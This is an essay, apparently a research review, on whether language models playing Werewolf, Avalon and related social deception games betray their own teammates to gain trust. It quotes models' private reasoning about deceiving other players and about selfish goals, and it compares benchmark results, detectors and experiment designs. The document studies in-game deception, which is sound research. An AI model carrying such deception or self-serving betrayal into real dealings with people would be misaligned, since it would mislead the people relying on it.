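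A wolf can gain from bussing because of the role reveal, but a partner is hard to spare when only two of the six players are wolves. If the wolves make a kill on the first night, five players vote the next day, and voting out a villager leaves the wolves one kill from victory. By the break-even rule, a wolf in that position should almost never give up a partner whom nobody suspects. In most of the betrayals that Foaster quotes from the wolves' side, the partner was already in trouble. In one exception, a wolf voted against her partner when she expected to be eliminated herself.

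### Partners who looked doomed

In one game, the village had built a strong case against Oscar, a wolf played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and nearly everyone was ready to vote for him. His partner reasoned that "my single vote won't save him" and voted for him too, to keep looking like a villager. In its private reasoning, the partner called this a "strategic sacrifice". But if it was right about the other votes, Oscar would have been voted out anyway, so this was distancing rather than bussing.

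Foaster's best-known example is similar. Mona and Grace, two wolves played by Moonshot's Kimi-K2, voted for each other on the first day. Grace reasoned that Mona already had five votes against her and that joining in would make Grace look decisive. Only six players were alive and Mona voted for Grace, so those five votes must have included Grace's own. Without it, Mona would still have faced four votes, so Grace wasn't sacrificing her either.

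Mona's vote is more unusual. She expected to die and hoped that voting for Grace would make the village doubt that they were partners. MafiaScum players call this a reverse bus. The wolves risked little, because one vote was unlikely to eliminate Grace. Mona herself could gain only a win for the team.

### Joining the accusers

A wolf played by Alibaba's Qwen3 turned on its partner, Liam, earlier, while the village was still debating. Liam had let slip that he knew whom the wolves had attacked in the night. When a villager, Oscar, pointed this out, the other wolf immediately agreed that it was "a massive red flag", named Liam as its top suspect and said it was 70 per cent inclined to vote for him. This could have been a real sacrifice if Liam still had a chance of persuading the village to spare him.

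Foaster considers the move too mechanical to be convincing and suggests that such quick betrayals can themselves look suspicious. But an honest villager who noticed Liam's mistake might well have said the same thing. The betrayal looks cold to readers who know the speaker is a wolf, but the other players didn't know that. None of the villagers quoted from that game remarks on the betrayal.

Kimi-K2-0905, a later version of Kimi-K2, comes closest to what human players mean by bussing. According to Foaster, when the village seems to be turning against the model's partner, the model often joins or even leads the attack, then uses the credit for catching a wolf to steer later votes. Foaster says this happened in "numerous games" but quotes none of them, so it is hard to tell how many of those partners could have survived.

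### Partners worth defending

Wolves played by xAI's Grok 4 tended to support each other, and in one game this exposed them. In the election for mayor, a wolf called Charlie received only two votes, his own and his partner Diana's. The two then defended each other in the debate. One villager complained that "when one is questioned, the other immediately rallies to protect them". The village voted Charlie out, and the witch poisoned Diana that night.

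In another game, Grok 4's wolves won because one stood by the other. On the second day, the real seer correctly named Bob as a wolf. Bob claimed to be the seer himself and called his accuser the wolf, and his partner Hugo backed him up. The only other villager left joined them in voting out the real seer. If Hugo had decided that Bob was doomed and voted against him, he would have given up a game that the wolves were about to win.

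Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro managed a similar rescue. Three villagers, including the seer, had accused a wolf of trying to get the player the witch had saved to come forward. His partner, without defending what he had said, argued that the three accusers were repeating one another and looked like a group of wolves. She then proposed voting out one of them, who happened to be the seer, and the village did.

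These rescues make it harder to judge the votes against doomed partners. The break-even rule depends on how likely the village is to eliminate the partner anyway, which a real player has to guess. Flash's wolf put the chance at nearly 100 per cent and may well have been right, but Hugo could have made the same estimate about Bob. A model that gives up on its partners too easily will lose some it could have saved, and each of those votes will seem harmless to the team in its private reasoning.

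### Whether betrayal won games

Foaster gives each model one Elo rating for its play as wolves and another for its play as villagers. An Elo rating rises with each win, and rises more when the opponent is stronger. The table lists each model's wolf rating beside Foaster's description of how the model treated its partners. It also shows, where available, how often the first day's vote removed a villager when the model played the wolves.

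| Model | Wolf rating | First-day votes that removed a villager | Treatment of partners, according to Foaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1508 | 93% | Plans closely with them |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1242 | – | No clear pattern |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | 1172 | – | Often joins or leads the attack on them |
| Kimi-K2 | 1168 | 53% | Gives them up to protect its disguise |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1163 | 60% | Works with them, but gives them up to survive |
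| Grok 4 | 1134 | – | Attacks and defends alongside them |
| GPT-5-mini | 1107 | 41% | Attacks alongside them |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1103 | 50% | Votes against them when they are doomed |
| Qwen3-235B | 1077 | 40% | Turns on them once they are exposed |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 931 | 14% | Repeats their arguments |

The strongest wolf, OpenAI's GPT-5, is not known for bussing, while Kimi-K2-0905, the model most inclined to bus, is a much weaker wolf. Under the usual Elo formula, a village that won half its games against Kimi-K2-0905's wolves would win only about one in eight against GPT-5's. But GPT-5 rarely had any reason to betray a partner, so its lead doesn't show that betrayal is a bad strategy. In about 28 of GPT-5's 30 games as the wolves, the village voted out a villager on the first day, so GPT-5 lost a partner that day only about twice. Qwen3 lost one on the first day in roughly 18 of its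 30 games.

Models whose wolves attract suspicion have more chances to vote against a partner, and they also lose more often. Bussing would therefore seem to hurt them even if it helped every time. A fair comparison would look at games in which the same model's partner was under equal suspicion, and check whether the wolves won more often after betraying the partner or after defending it.

The two versions of Kimi-K2 are a slightly better comparison, because they come from the same family. According to Foaster, the newer version replaced many of the older one's daring bluffs with calculated betrayals. Its wolf rating barely changed, rising by four points. But this doesn't show that bussing made no difference, because the older version also gave up partners and Moonshot may have changed much else between the two.

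The descriptions are also open to doubt. They are Foaster's own impressions of the games, and the company reports no count of votes against partners. It gives Grok 4 and GPT-5-mini identical one-sentence summaries of how they play as wolves. It also lists too much bussing among the typical faults of small models such as GPT-5-mini, but its profile of that model describes two wolves who work closely together.

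Bussing failed in at least one quoted game, where Grok 4 played the village against Qwen3's wolves. Two wolves, Eve and Oscar, voted for each other in the mayoral election, then attacked each other in the debates. After the village voted Eve out, the witch concluded that Oscar had turned on Eve to gain trust, and poisoned him. In another game, a witch played by GPT-5 gave "late bussing for cover" as one of her reasons for poisoning the last wolf. A busser in this game has to convince the witch as well as the majority, because the witch can kill without a vote. Both witches were right, but Foaster doesn't report how often witches poisoned honest accusers for similar reasons.

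### Selfish and team-minded wolves

A wolf can vote against a partner to help the team or just to save itself, and its private reasoning often mentions both. Foaster presents Flash's vote against Oscar as choosing survival over loyalty, but Flash had also written that the vote served "the long-term win condition for the werewolf team". One way to separate the two motives is to change the wolf's goal and see whether it treats its partner differently.

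*Even More Deception* did this in eight-player games with two wolves. One player at a time either kept its normal goal, was told to care only about its own survival, or secretly worked for the other side. The experiment covered four models, with 30 games for each combination of model, role and goal. To find typical strategies, the researchers used a computer to group similar pieces of private reasoning, then read the three pieces closest to the centre of each group.

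Wolves with the normal goal usually defended a suspected partner and tried to direct attention elsewhere. Those who cared only about surviving never defended a partner, and mentioned their partner only to ask for support. Wolves secretly working for the village tended to target their partner first. Models can therefore abandon a partner for selfish reasons, but these models did so when told to put themselves first.

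The wolves in these games may be more loyal than those in Foaster's because of the rules as much as the models. Votes stay secret and nobody learns the roles of eliminated players, so bussing earns a wolf far less trust than it does in Foaster's games, and defending a partner makes more sense.

Wolf teams sometimes won more often when one wolf was selfish. The village won about 71 per cent of ordinary games, averaged over the four models, but only 33 per cent when Qwen 3.5 27B played a wolf that cared only about surviving, and 40 per cent when Gemma 4 31B played that role. GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3 70B showed no clear change. A selfish wolf still needs the wolves to win to survive to the end, so its aim overlaps with the team's. The selfish wolves may have done better because defending a partner had linked the two, or because they were more careful in general. *Even More Deception* doesn't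 separate these explanations, and each figure comes from just 30 games.

The other players hardly ever noticed that someone's goal had changed. Twice a day, they had to say whether anyone was pursuing a goal other than the one their role implied, and more than 90 per cent of the time they said nobody was. So even if a village correctly recognised that a wolf had betrayed a partner, it would probably not know whether the betrayal was selfish.

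*Objective Misalignment in LLM-based Multi Agent Social Deception Game*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, appears to be an earlier account of the same research, so it adds little independent support. According to its abstract, players with altered goals often achieved them. In the longer paper, however, players on the village's side whose only goal was to survive were not significantly more likely to do so.

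### Counting votes and accusations

*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a collection of 22 social games for language models, records how often wolves voted for a partner who was still alive, which Foaster did not count. It gives this rate for each of ten models, across 270 games. The models were released in 2024 or 2025 and range from the very small Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini.

Some of the votes in this count may not have been attempts to gain trust. In a six-player game, a wolf who voted at random on the first day would choose its partner one time in five. Accidental votes are a particular concern with weak models. He and colleagues found that in most games of this kind, the smallest models playing against the hidden team were not reliably better than chance at voting for its members. A small model's vote for its own partner could likewise be a mistake. The count also combines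 votes that decided a partner's fate with votes that made no difference.

*Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* may also measure how often wolves vote against their partners. It reports a "role hit rate" of 2.5 to 17.5 per cent for wolves in six sets of 20 games, compared with 47 to 73 per cent for the village's side. If a hit is a vote against a wolf, the wolves' hits are votes against their partners. That reading would explain why wolves score so low even though they know who all the wolves are. The rate has no obvious link with winning, since the wolves won 10 per cent of their games both in the set with the lowest rate and in the set with the highest.

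Among newer models, accusations are easier to estimate. For *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven open models, most released in 2026, play 200 seven-player games with two wolves each. The models received the rules and a record of events but no advice on strategy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then picked out 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. Forty model configurations read the games from a villager's point of view and reported how each message changed their suspicion of the accuser and of the target.

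The paper doesn't report how often wolves accused each other, but its averages contain a clue. Take the smallest models, when they were judging wolves they already distrusted. Their suspicion of the accuser fell by 0.03 points on average if the target was a fellow wolf, by 0.63 if the target was a villager, and by 0.56 overall. If these averages count every judgement equally, about 12 per cent of the accusations must have been against a fellow wolf:

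0.12 × 0.03 + 0.88 × 0.63 ≈ 0.56

Other groups of models averaged similar or slightly lower shares, so wolves seem to aim roughly one accusation in ten at their partners. A wolf choosing a target at random on the first day, after one night kill, would name its partner one time in five. These wolves therefore accused their partners about half as often as they would have by chance, though this exaggerates the difference because some of their accusations came after the partner had died.

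The same method suggests that about two-thirds of the villagers' accusations were against wolves. An accusation was thus about six or seven times as likely to be right if it came from a villager than if it came from a wolf. A correct accusation in these games was therefore good evidence that the accuser was loyal, with a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.15 for the accuser being a wolf. But the estimate covers mild suspicions as well as direct accusations, and it doesn't show whether the wolves later voted to eliminate the partners they had accused.

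Anyone could check this directly, because Yang and colleagues have published their game logs. *Even More Deception* has also published its games, whose players include Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, both from 2026. It charts how players' votes changed with their goals, but it doesn't show whether a wolf's vote against a partner changed the outcome. That would require working out, for each such vote, whether the partner would have been eliminated without it.

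### Fixed habits and other games

A language model could bus at the right rate on average and still be predictable. A wolf who always busses in the same situation is easier to catch than one who does it only sometimes. An experiment by Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, suggests why a language model might struggle to vary its play. They asked GPT-4 to play rock-paper-scissors 100 times. Each time, it correctly explained that it should choose each move with equal probability, but it still chose rock far too often.

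To correct such habits in Werewolf, Xu and colleagues had a language model suggest several different actions and trained a smaller network to choose among them by playing against a variety of opponents. This design, first published in 2023, could also be used to study bussing. If training made the network choose votes against partners more often than the language model did by itself, that would suggest that such votes help wolves win, at least against the opponents it trained with.

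Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus have also played a few dozen games of Blood on the Clocktower, a more complex relative of Werewolf in which every player has a special character. The evil players know one another and can send private messages, but the models made little use of this. When the instructions suggested ways to coordinate, they followed the suggestions but did not coordinate beyond them.

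In one game, an evil player called Susan tried to get a good player executed by making a false claim about the rules. Her teammate Olivia publicly called the argument wrong and voted against the execution. Privately, Olivia wrote that she needed to "distance myself from Susan who's making terrible plays". Her vote may have helped save an opponent, but it didn't put Susan up for execution, so this was distancing as well. Susan was the Demon, whose execution normally wins the game for the good side, so her teammates would seldom have had reason to vote her out.

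### What an accuser gains

The judgements that Yang and colleagues collected also show that accusing a partner earned a wolf hardly any more trust than accusing a villager did, even though it put a teammate in danger. Their scale runs from −3 (almost certainly a villager) to +3 (almost certainly a wolf). When a wolf accused its partner, observers with no strong opinion of the accuser became 0.45 points less suspicious of it and 0.66 points more suspicious of the partner. When a wolf accused a villager, their suspicion of the accuser fell by 0.39 points.

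This is to be expected before a role reveal, because the observers don't yet know that the target is a wolf. Most of the credit for bussing should come after the village learns that the accusation was right, but the experiment didn't measure that. It did show that the tactic can backfire. Observers who already distrusted the wolf became 0.29 points more suspicious of it when it accused a partner, but 0.20 points less suspicious when it accused a villager.

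Accusing other players may win a wolf less trust from stronger models. In a smaller test with six closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a direct accusation by a wolf raised suspicion of that wolf by 0.50 points on average, whereas it had lowered suspicion by 0.08 among the largest open models. These averages combine accusations against partners with the more common ones against villagers, so they don't isolate the effect of bussing. The closed models became less suspicious of an accusing wolf only if they had trusted it beforehand.

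## Whether the models find the tactic without being told

A wolf that turns on its partner may have worked out for itself that the betrayal will earn trust. It may also be acting on a hint in its prompt, repeating advice from a strategy guide, or just voting with everyone else. To say that a model discovered the tactic, four premises have to hold:

1. The model really makes the sacrifice.
2. Its prompt did not suggest it.
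3. The model was not repeating advice from the text it was trained on.
4. It chose the act for the credibility, not by following the majority or by mistake.

None of the experiments described so far establishes all four. The evidence that models make the sacrifice at all is clearer in Avalon than in Werewolf. GPT-5.1's spies in Avalon often let early missions succeed, whereas most of the Werewolf betrayals Foaster quotes were votes against partners who were going to be eliminated anyway.

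*Triadic Werewolf* adds a count from 60 games of Werewolf in which GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 or Llama 3.3 70B played every role. A wolf voted for its partner on the first ballot of the first day in 11 games, compared with about 14 expected if both wolves had voted at random. The first ballot also doesn't eliminate anyone. The accused players defend themselves and then a second vote decides, so a wolf can vote for its partner on the first ballot without voting to eliminate it on the second.

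### What the prompts suggest

Ellawela instructs the spies in his Avalon games to appear trustworthy and to choose their cards "strategically". His prompts, which he prints in full, don't include the idea that a successful mission would make a spy look trustworthy. But they include both the aim of looking trustworthy and the option of playing "success", so the model only has to connect the two.

The wording was the same at every effort level, so it can't explain why spies passed more often when the model reasoned for longer. Extra reasoning may have helped the model plan, but it may also have given it more time to recall advice or to wonder what "strategically" was meant to hint at.

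The models may also have got the idea from memory. In most of these games, players could read their own assessments of the previous three games, including any early pass that had worked. A model that learned the tactic this way would still have made a kind of discovery, but only the first pass in a series of games could show a model thinking of it unaided. Ellawela also ran ten five-player games without memory, but he doesn't report their passes separately.

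*AvalonBench* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. An appendix on human strategies recommends that spies pass early missions, a tactic it calls "sleeper agent". The models probably never saw this advice. The agents' prompts, printed in a different appendix, explain the rules and roles and ask a spy on a mission whether it wants the mission to succeed or fail. This isn't certain, because the paper also mentions a tutorial on how to decide in each phase and prints only some of its prompts.

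One of those prompts even discourages deception with the instruction "do not pretend to be other roles throughout the game". This may be part of the reason that, as Light and colleagues noticed, evil players often gave themselves away although the rules advised against it.

Their results contain no clear early pass either. Their example of a sleeper agent is an Assassin who proposes a team of himself and two loyal players, but the example doesn't show which card he would play. In 30 games where GPT-3.5 played the Assassin and the players could talk, all the evil side's wins came from naming Merlin, and none came from failing three missions. A simple programmed Assassin won that second way in 43 per cent of games. GPT-3.5 may often have played "success". If so, it gained little, even though the programmed loyal players favoured teams that had succeeded before.

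Other prompts range from neutral to explicit:

| Study | What the secret player is told | Does it suggest a sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The rules and a record of events | No |
| Light and colleagues | Fail three missions without being identified | No, in the prompts they print |
| Ellawela | Sabotage, appear trustworthy, choose cards "strategically" | Leaves it open |
| *Triadic Werewolf* | Never vote out a teammate unless your cover requires it | Yes, as an exception |
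| Bauer, in one of his prompts | Play like a cautious liberal early on | Yes |

The prompt in *Triadic Werewolf* spells out an exception that lets a wolf vote out its partner, so such a vote doesn't show that the model found the tactic on its own. The best evidence from a neutral prompt comes from Yang and colleagues. Their wolves sometimes accused their partners, but less often than expected by chance, and an accusation is usually only distancing.

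Foaster's account of its benchmark doesn't include the prompts, so its quotations can't show that the wolves thought of betrayal unaided. The prompts for *Werewolf Arena* are in its public code, so anyone can check what they include about partners. In the paper's own example, the seer exposed a wolf called Ginger, and her partner Jackson made the highest possible bid to speak next. His private reasoning shows that he wanted to defend her.

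Some experiments can't show whether models find the tactic on their own, because the deceiver has no teammate to sacrifice. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reports 14,000 games played by ten models in Mini-Mafia, which has one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. A model could top the benchmark's deception ranking without ever having to choose between a teammate and its own reputation.

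### What the models may have read

Even with a completely neutral prompt, a model may have learned the tactic from existing text rather than worked it out itself. MafiaScum Wiki and other public guides explain bussing. *AvalonBench*, a paper written to test language models, has been online since 2023, so later models, including GPT-5.1, may have learned the sleeper agent strategy from it.

The models know the tactic by name. Grok 4, playing the witch, called bussing "a common wolf tactic" when it explained why it would poison a wolf who had turned on his partner. Kimi-K2, playing Grace, voted against her doomed partner Mona and expected the vote to make her look "townie", forum slang for looking like a villager. Foaster's prompts might have used the same slang, but Grok 4's description of the tactic as common suggests that it already knew about it.

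Qwen3 applied the known idea of gaining trust through self-sacrifice where it made no sense. The village was about to vote out Grace, a wolf played by Qwen3, when she tried to vote for herself. The program blocked the vote, and she tried again. Her private reasoning was that "by appearing willing to self-sacrifice, I build immense town credibility". But if she had been voted out, the role reveal would have shown everyone that she was a wolf.

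Grace copied a gesture that human villagers mostly use to protect the seer or the medium, according to Ito and Grimbergen. Foaster concludes that Qwen3 seems to work from a "pre-compiled playbook" of moves. That is a reasonable guess, though the model could also have come up with a bad plan itself.

Foaster also found that larger models planned more elaborately. The weakest models playing as wolves spent the night repeating the same proposal, while the strongest divided up roles and planned to bus a partner if it became advantageous. Larger models usually reason better and also remember more of their training data, so this finding doesn't show whether they invented the tactic or recalled it.

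One way to trace an idea is to have the model keep notes. *Triadic Werewolf* did this for the Jester, a player who wins alone if the village votes them out. In half the games, a model wrote lessons after each game for the next Jester to read. About 71 per cent of DeepSeek's lessons involved imitating a wolf, but its prompt had already told it to act like a bad werewolf. A more specific lesson was to vote for someone other than the main suspect, to look like a wolf deflecting attention, but only after the main suspect had gone.

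The prompt didn't contain that advice about timing, so DeepSeek may have worked it out from play. If wolves kept similar notes, a researcher could see whether they bussed from the beginning or started only after a game in which it had worked. Only the Jester kept notes in this experiment, and it's unclear how much they helped. DeepSeek's Jester won four of its first five games with notes and three of the next five.

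### Votes that follow suspicion

Votes for the Jester also show how easily a strange vote can be mistaken for a clever one. The wolves' prompt included a warning that they would lose if the village voted out the Jester and advice not to vote for anyone who seemed too suspicious, but it didn't identify the Jester. At least one GPT-4.1 wolf still voted for the Jester on the first day in 60 to 70 per cent of games, compared with about a quarter if the wolves had voted at random.

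In a rerun with about 30 games per condition and roles reshuffled for each game, the rate reached 93 per cent when the Jester could read its notes. The models were therefore not just reacting to a particular player's name.

The wolves had little to gain by joining the village's vote against the Jester just to look helpful, because the game ends if the Jester is voted out. A simpler explanation is that they voted for whoever looked most suspicious. Players found the Jester about as suspicious as the wolves, and much more suspicious than the villagers. When DeepSeek-V3.1 later read the transcripts and guessed everyone's role, it identified the Jester only 25 per cent of the time, no better than chance among four roles.

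The wolves knew more than that outside reader, though, because each wolf knew its partner. Any other player who looked like a wolf had to be either the Jester or a wrongly suspected member of the village. GPT-4.1's wolves mostly failed to use this information.

A wolf that votes against whoever looks most suspicious will sometimes vote against its partner, and that vote will look like a calculated betrayal. GPT-4.1's wolves didn't follow suspicion completely blindly, since they voted against their partners on the first ballot in only two of 20 games. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose wolf voted against the doomed Oscar, generally repeated what other players were already saying, so it could have cast that vote without considering its reputation.

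Timing could help separate the two explanations. In some games, Foaster recorded how each player intended to vote before and after every speech. If a wolf turned against its partner before most of the village did, it wasn't just following the majority. A count of such cases would be much better evidence than the final votes.

Avalon is better for testing this because mission cards are secret, so a spy choosing a card has no majority to follow. A spy could still pass a mission by mistake, but more reasoning should make such mistakes rarer. Early passes instead became more common with more reasoning, so GPT-5.1 was probably passing on purpose, though Ellawela's games are too few to be sure.

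### Private reasoning as evidence of motive

The most direct evidence that a model busses on purpose is a written statement that it will betray a partner to gain trust. This evidence is strongest when the model writes the statement before acting and then carries out the rest of the plan. GPT-5's wolves once agreed during the night to kill Oscar, cast suspicion on Bob and let Bob and another villager, Jules, accuse each other. The next day, Bob answered the wolves' criticism and then questioned Jules, as an observer could have predicted from the plan.

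Ellawela's prompt tells a spy to give its card first and its reasoning second. Because a language model writes its answer in order, the reasoning may only justify a card it has already named, which makes it weaker evidence of the spy's motive than reasoning written before the choice. GPT-5.1 also reasons before it answers, but the prompt doesn't ask for that earlier text. Ellawela quotes none of the spies' reasons, although they would be the obvious place to look for the motive behind an early pass.

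The wording of a question can also produce the answer. After every public statement in *Triadic Werewolf*, a prompt reminded the speaker of its role and asked it to analyse its own deception. DeepSeek's wolves classed all 344 of their statements as deceptive. They may never have said anything honest, or the model may have given the answer expected of a wolf because the prompt had reminded it of its role.

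Even sincere reasoning can mix several motives without showing which of them mattered, as it did when Flash's wolf voted against Oscar. Researchers could find out by replaying the game from just before the vote and changing one fact at a time. For example, they could change the game so that one vote would save Oscar. If the wolf still voted against him, his hopeless position wasn't the real reason, but if she voted to save him, it probably was. Researchers can repeat this with a language model as often as they like, whereas a human player would remember the first attempt.

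### Whether recall counts against a player

Most people learn bussing by reading about it or having a friend do it to them, and that doesn't make them worse players. They still have to recognise when to use it, just as a chess player does with an opening learned from a book. By the same standard, a model that uses bussing at the right moment is a competent wolf, even if it recalled the tactic rather than inventing it.

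This is a good answer to the claim that a betrayal is mere repetition, but it doesn't show that the model discovered anything. The difference matters for predicting what the model will do in a situation that no guide describes. A player has to understand why the rule "vote out a doomed partner" works to adapt it when the game changes.

Qwen3's vote against itself is poor play, even if recalling the tactic from training data is acceptable. Kimi-K2's Grace may also have drawn on training data, but she used the tactic sensibly because she stayed in the game and could benefit from it.

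### A test that could settle it

A better experiment would give the players the rules, their roles and their goals, and leave out words such as "deceive", "trustworthy" and "strategically". It would also need an unfamiliar game with the same incentives, because a model could easily recognise Mafia even if the werewolves were renamed.

For example, seven farmers might share a reservoir, two of whom secretly win if it runs dry. Each season, three farmers run the pumps, and each secretly adds or drains water. The others see only the final level. If one of the two adds water early, they hurt their own side but may be trusted with the pumps again.

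The experiment would then vary whether trust is useful. The farmers would choose each season's crew in some games, while in others a lottery would choose it, so a good reputation wouldn't help anyone join a later crew. If a model adds water to gain trust, it should stop when a lottery chooses the crew. If it keeps adding water, it is probably confused or following a habit.

A similar test for bussing could use programmed villagers. In the seven-player game with a partner in moderate danger, bussing is worthwhile only if it cuts the surviving wolf's later risk to below about 70 per cent of the level under random voting. The test could include some villagers who halve the risk for anyone who has voted against a wolf, which is enough to make bussing worthwhile, and others who reduce it by only a tenth. Telling the model this rule might reveal the tactic, so the test could instead provide records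 of earlier games in which villagers earned trust by voting out wolves but no wolf bussed.

Six games per condition would be far too few. If sacrifices fell from 60 to 30 per cent when gaining trust no longer helped, an experiment would need about 42 games per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. This is feasible, since Costa and Vicente ran 100 games for each of 140 combinations of models. They also found that players called Bob did 2.2 percentage points better than players called Diana, and that detectives gained 7.1 points from speaking last, so names and speaking order should change from game to game.

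A model might still recognise the reservoir scenario as a version of Avalon and apply what it has read. The experiment could detect this by making the first season count for more than the later ones, so that the usual advice to cooperate early becomes bad advice. A model that had worked out the incentives would drain the reservoir first and earn trust later, when cooperating would set it back less, whereas one repeating the advice would still add water in the first season.

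## Telling a sacrifice from an honest vote

When a village votes out a wolf, the wolf's partner may vote the same way as an honest villager, and the two votes look identical in the record. To tell them apart, the other players have to consider when each vote came, what the voter said beforehand and what the voter did next. Wolves and villagers should differ in all three, but data support only some of these differences, and the rest are players' lore.

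It would help most to know how often human wolves vote against teammates. The ten old webDiplomacy games give only a rough idea, but there is a better figure for villagers. *Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that villagers voted for a wolf 76.7 per cent of the time in 51 games by experienced players, but it doesn't report how often wolves did.

### The timing and weight of the vote

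A wolf loses nothing by voting against a partner who is certain to be voted out, so a vote cast after the outcome is settled does little to distinguish wolves from villagers. Villagers also join late, and when Ye and colleagues trained their Werewolf model, MaKTO, they even treated it as a mistake for a villager to split from the villagers' majority when there was no seer to follow. Most of the betrayals Foaster quotes came when the partner already looked lost, which is some evidence that timing matters. If everyone votes at the same moment, timing can be judged from the debate instead, by counting how many players had already said they would vote for the wolf.

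A decisive vote is much better evidence of loyalty to the village than one that doesn't change the outcome. A wolf has a strong reason to withhold the vote that would kill a partner, while a villager is glad to cast it. This is an inference from a partner's value to the wolves, not a finding from real voting data.

Switching a wolf's vote to the other candidate is a better test of whether it was decisive than removing it. If a wolf helps vote out its partner 5–3, removing the wolf's vote leaves 4–3, and the partner is still eliminated. But a loyal wolf would have voted for the other candidate, making it 4–4. The count also misses any votes that the wolf's speeches won.

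### The arguments around the vote

Villagers usually become suspicious gradually, whereas a wolf may defend a partner until doing so becomes too dangerous, then suddenly turn on them. Players therefore tend to give more credit to an accuser who voiced the suspicion early. This is mostly folk wisdom among players, and wolves can prepare for it.

In one of Ye and colleagues' sample games, a wolf said that the next speaker, secretly its partner, had to be either the seer or a wolf, and threatened to vote for them. The partner then claimed to be the seer, called the first wolf a likely werewolf and promised to check them that night. But the partner voted for a villager. If either wolf had died later, the other could have cited the quarrel as evidence of innocence. An early suspicion should count in a speaker's favor only if they acted on it when doing so could have hurt the wolves.

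Players also ask whether an accuser's reasons rest on public facts. A villager has only those facts to reason from, while a wolf already knows who the wolves are and may reach the right answer too quickly. In a small sample of five Mafia games labelled by hand, Ibraheem and colleagues found that villagers expressed confusion roughly once for every four players, while mafia members never did.

But a wolf can use the same test to accuse someone else. In the sample game, the villager speculated about which dead player had been the seer, and the false seer accused the villager of revealing "inside information" that the villager did not have.

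The accused wolf's response is weaker evidence. A wolf should fight back against an honest accuser, who is a real threat, but may give in too calmly when the accuser is its partner. Epicmafia players warn about this, but their advice is lore, and two wolves can easily stage an argument.

### What the voter does with the trust

The tactic works only if the surviving wolf later benefits from the trust, so the next elimination is a good place to look for signs of bussing. Leading that vote proves little by itself, because a villager who has just caught a wolf will want to lead it too. Leading it is more suspicious if the target turns out to be a villager.

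Even then, honest players are often wrong, and almost a quarter of the villagers' votes in the 51 games were not for wolves. Foaster's description of Kimi-K2-0905 fits this pattern but includes no count. In a seven-player game, the village also has little time to notice, because the last wolf only has to survive two votes.

### When loyalty gives a wolf away

Refusing to sacrifice a partner also leaves evidence, as it did when Grok 4's wolves kept defending each other. Ye and colleagues report a game in which MaKTO played all six villagers against three human wolves. On the first night the wolves attacked one of their own, and the witch used the only antidote to save that player. The attack made the wolf look like a victim, and the risk was fairly low, since MaKTO's witch saved someone on every first night in a separate test against GPT-4o's wolves.

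The next day, the rescued wolf claimed to be the seer. Both partners supported the claim, but so did the witch, the guard and an ordinary villager. The village voted out the real seer by six votes to three.

By the second day the witch had changed sides. The witch and two villagers said they would vote to eliminate the false seer, and the guard agreed to follow the witch. The two partners spoke last and supported the false seer, who was voted out five to three. The witch poisoned one partner that night, and the village voted out the other the next day. One villager explained that this player had joined the wolves in voting against the real seer, while the good players had voted out the false one.

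The second vote completely separated the wolves from the honest players. Three of the false seer's five supporters on the first day were honest, but all three changed their minds on the second day, leaving only wolves in support.

But the partners were already under suspicion before that vote. One villager had named all three wolves from the first day's votes and asked the witch to poison one of the partners. Another had wrongly concluded from the same votes that the witch was a wolf. The game also didn't reveal the false seer's role, so the villagers had to judge the partners' loyalty without knowing for certain that the seer was a wolf.

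The partners' loyalty wasn't clearly a mistake. When they spoke, four players were leaning against the false seer and one villager was undecided. That villager's vote would have given the wolves a 4–4 tie. In its speech, the false seer had accused two of the surviving players, treated the guard and the witch as genuine, and left out three others, two of whom were the partners. Nobody mentioned this clue.

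A seven-player game in the same paper shows how much can depend on such a vote. The village had voted out a false seer, whom only one other player had supported. After the next night, the four players left were the real seer, a player the seer had cleared, the false seer's supporter, and a player who had voted against the false seer. If the false seer was a wolf, the last wolf was one of the latter two. The player who had voted against the false seer insisted that the supporter was guilty because "werewolves wouldn't go against their own". If accepted, this argument would also clear the player making it.

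Ye and colleagues don't give the two players' roles, but the seer had good reason to suspect the supporter. Suppose villagers vote for a wolf 77 per cent of the time and wolves vote for a partner 30 per cent of the time. There are two possibilities:

- The supporter is the wolf. A wolf stayed loyal and a villager voted correctly: 0.70 × 0.77 = 0.54.
- The other player is the wolf. A wolf voted against a partner and a villager voted wrongly: 0.30 × 0.23 = 0.07.

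By Bayes' rule, the probability that the supporter is the wolf is about 89 per cent. If wolves voted against their partners 60 per cent of the time, it would still be 69 per cent.

### Programs that look for traitors

Researchers have also trained programs to estimate who is on the secret team, but these programs don't estimate whether a particular vote or success card was a sacrifice.

| Program | Training data | Test | Result |
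|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers by Ibraheem and colleagues | 39 Mafia games | 5 games | The best two found 5 of the 10 mafia members |
| GRAIL, by Rahimirad and colleagues | Over 100,000 Avalon games, without the conversation | 80 games against programs, plus games against novice human players | Won 75% against programs and 67% against people |
| Best AVCORP detector by Saad and colleagues | 225 synthetic Avalon games | 25 synthetic games and 20 human games | Named exactly the two spies in 18 and 7 games |

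The text classifiers date from 2022 and use two early language models, BERT and GPT-2. The best two labelled 74 per cent of players correctly, compared with 62 per cent for random guessing. Calling everyone a villager would also have scored 74 per cent, because 29 of the 39 players in the test were villagers. The classifiers were more useful for ranking the players in each game by how suspicious they seemed.

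The classifiers don't account for bussing, because they don't use votes. Mafia members in the hand-labelled games named other players for elimination twice as often as villagers did, so accusing people can make a player look guilty. In one test game, the GPT-2 classifier gave a villager who kept accusing others a 98 per cent chance of being mafia. A mafia member who accused a partner and a villager who made an honest accusation might both get high scores.

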